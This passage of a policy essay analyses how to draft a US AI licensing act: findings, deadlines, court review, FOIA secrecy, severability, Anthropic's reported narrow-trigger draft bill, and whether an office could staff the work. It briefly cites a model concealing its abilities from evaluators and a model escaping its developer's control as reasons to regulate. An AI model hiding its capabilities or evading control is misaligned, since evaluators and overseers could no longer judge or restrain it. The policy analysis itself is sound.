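A licensing act should have a section of congressional findings, which the July FRONTIER text lacks. Each demanding condition should have its own finding. For the testing condition, Congress might find that some models can help a novice grow a dangerous virus and that tests before release can detect this ability. For the condition requiring access to weights, it might find that a model can conceal abilities from evaluators who only ask it questions.

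Judges don't have to accept what Congress finds, but they take it seriously if it rests on evidence. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997), the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to uphold a rule that made cable companies carry local television stations. The majority relied heavily on the evidence behind the law, which included years of congressional hearings. Sponsors of an AI licensing bill should therefore put test results and incident reports on the record before Congress votes.

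Findings can also help a challenger. If Congress mentioned only biological weapons in its findings, the office would have more trouble defending tests for hacking. If Congress condemned models for spreading dangerous ideas, a developer could quote that finding to show that the license targets speech because of its content.

### Deadlines and judges

The model license gives the office 45 days to approve a release or ask a federal court to block it. If the office does neither, the developer may go ahead. The Supreme Court allowed customs officers only 14 days to start a case over seized photographs, so the office would have to show that its tests need the extra time. It could shorten the wait by starting testing before the developer formally applied.

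Court review helps only if it is quick. The July FRONTIER text would send every challenge to an emergency order to the federal trial court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. A single court would develop some expertise, and developers couldn't pick a court they expected to favor them. But the July text mostly bars developers from asking the court to suspend an order temporarily before it becomes final. A licensing act should allow such requests, although judges would then sometimes have to decide within days whether a model is dangerous, with little technical help.

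An emergency order should also specify how it can be lifted. Under the July text, each order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must respond within 14 days when a developer asks to have it lifted. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. Courts insist on clear language when someone can go to prison, so requiring an order to describe the dangerous acts "with reasonable particularity" protects the government as well as the developer.

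### Keeping reports secret

A license that requires developers to submit secrets needs an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can request federal records. The July FRONTIER text exempts the assessment reports that verification organizations send to the regulator. It does not exempt incident reports or the unredacted documents that developers must submit when they publish a redacted version. To withhold those, the regulator would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information, and might have to defend their use in court one request at a time.

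Even the July text's exemption for assessment reports is flawed, because it cites only section 552 as a whole. Since 2009, FOIA has required any new statute that exempts records from disclosure to cite 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(3), FOIA's third exemption, by number. A court might honor Congress's obvious intention anyway, but a journalist or competitor could argue that the reports must be released, and adding the citation would easily prevent that argument.

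Secrecy makes it harder for the public to check whether the office is doing its job. The July text partly makes up for this with an annual report to Congress and the president, starting in 2028, that would combine incidents and remove companies' names. But there are so few frontier developers that readers may still guess which company had which incident.

### If a court strikes down one condition

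When part of a statute is unconstitutional, courts normally keep the rest if it can work on its own and Congress would have wanted to keep it. Congress can state that intent in a severability clause, which the July FRONTIER text lacks. A court would probably save the rest of a licensing act even without the clause, but a developer could argue that Congress would never have created a license without its central test.

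With a simple severability clause, a court could strike down the testing condition and leave everything else, and the office would then have to license models that nobody had tested. Congress could instead write a fallback that requires developers to run the tests and report the results, but not to pass them before release. A 1985 budget law included a similar backup in case courts rejected its main procedure. The Supreme Court did so a year later, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, and the backup took effect. However, a fallback may make it easier for a judge to strike down the stronger version, because doing so causes less disruption.

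The statute should also end each restriction on state regulation if a court strikes down the federal condition that replaced that regulation. Otherwise, if a court struck down the federal duties in the July text but left its ban on new state duties in place, nobody could regulate the same risks until Congress acted again. In its June framework, Anthropic similarly argues that states should keep full authority unless Congress passes a strong federal law.

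### Anthropic's narrow trigger

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill in Congress, after Politico had obtained a copy. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a model could be blocked only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue the order.

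The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model and override some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Under these rules, Commerce Secretary Lutnick probably couldn't have forced Fable offline with a letter.

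This proposal would be among the easiest of those before Congress to defend in court. The government would have to bring the case and prove the danger, much as the film-censorship precedents require, and officials would have very little discretion to abuse. MONITOR instead requires approval before release, and the SAFE draft's broader standard of unacceptable danger leaves more room for political judgment.

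The narrow trigger could fail badly against an unlikely but enormous danger. Suppose evaluators find that a model gives novices real help with a virus, and estimate a 2 percent chance that someone will use it within two years to kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths, four times the draft's threshold. Under MONITOR, the government could withhold approval, and under SAFE, the Secretary could probably block the release. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to convince a judge that a small chance spread over two years is "imminent", and it could easily lose.

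Defining "imminent" could prevent some of that trouble. The July FRONTIER text also requires imminence for an emergency order, but it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A risk can be present today even if the disaster is two years away, so the government could argue that the virus model qualifies. The developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless. Congress could settle the argument by defining a risk as imminent if the harm might become impossible to prevent before the ordinary procedure ended.

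The October trigger is narrower than some of the options Anthropic published in June. In its June framework, Anthropic suggested that an agency might act on a "significant" risk, and it listed automated AI research as a fourth danger. It also suggested that an agency could block a developer's further models if the developer had skipped a required evaluation or given the evaluator too little time or access. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the framework, which is only loosely true of the blocking power.

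Those procedural grounds suggest a sensible compromise for the model license. The office could refuse a license if the developer skipped or failed a required test, or kept the evaluator out. A judge can check such facts fairly easily, and no official has to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. The office would need to show imminent danger only for an emergency order. But a model that passed every test and worried evaluators for a new reason would still go on sale unless the danger were imminent or the office could write a new test in time.

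Anthropic's draft also drew criticism for letting developers pay their evaluators as long as the amount didn't depend on the results. Bot Mutiny relays TechCrunch's objection that it isn't clear how this condition would stop payments from influencing an evaluation. The objection is fair, since an evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The June framework had better ideas, including paying evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random. The model license could adopt both if the fee cap allowed for paying auditors out of the oversight fee.

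The narrow approach may also have trouble passing. According to Bot Mutiny, Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups were already resisting the Senate leaders' bill because they wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models.

### Whether an office could run the license

A well-drafted license still needs people who can run its tests. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha and colleagues, warns that lawyers propose AI rules that may be technically impossible, while computer scientists propose rules that may be illegal. It also questions whether government had the technical and institutional capacity for licensing. Evaluators have better tests now than in 2024, but the doubt about institutional capacity still holds.

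The July FRONTIER text creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in one sentence of its definitions. Within 180 days of enactment, this official would have to write rules on safety frameworks, auditors' licenses and changes to models, and set up confidential channels for reports. The text authorizes no budget and no special pay for technical staff, and the fees it allows from developers cover only the cost of registering them. An earlier discussion draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

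Delay at the office would also postpone the developers' duties. The largest developers would not have to hire a verification organization until a year after the office licensed the first one with room for a client. If the office never licensed one, that duty would never begin. A licensing act could avoid this by including simple interim tests that apply until the office writes its own.

The method of appointment is also unusual, because the Commerce Secretary alone would choose the Under Secretary, while the Senate normally confirms officials of that rank. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a cabinet secretary to appoint the members of a health panel because the secretary could remove them at will and review their recommendations. The Under Secretary's appointment should be valid on the same reasoning, and Congress could make it more legally secure by stating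 that the Secretary may overrule the Under Secretary. But that would also expose decisions about individual models to more political pressure. Senate confirmation would remove the legal doubt without requiring that the Secretary have this power, but it would mean a slower start.

Whether the office could meet the 45-day deadline would depend on its staffing. Suppose five developers each submit six models or major updates a year, and each application occupies six evaluators for the full 45 days. One team of six could handle about eight applications a year, so four teams, or 24 people, could cover all 30 if they arrived evenly. They probably wouldn't, because competitors tend to release models close together. If ten applications arrived at once, the office would need 60 evaluators, while the EU's whole evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Congress could allow a single 30-day extension when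 applications pile up, which a court would be more likely to accept than an open-ended delay.
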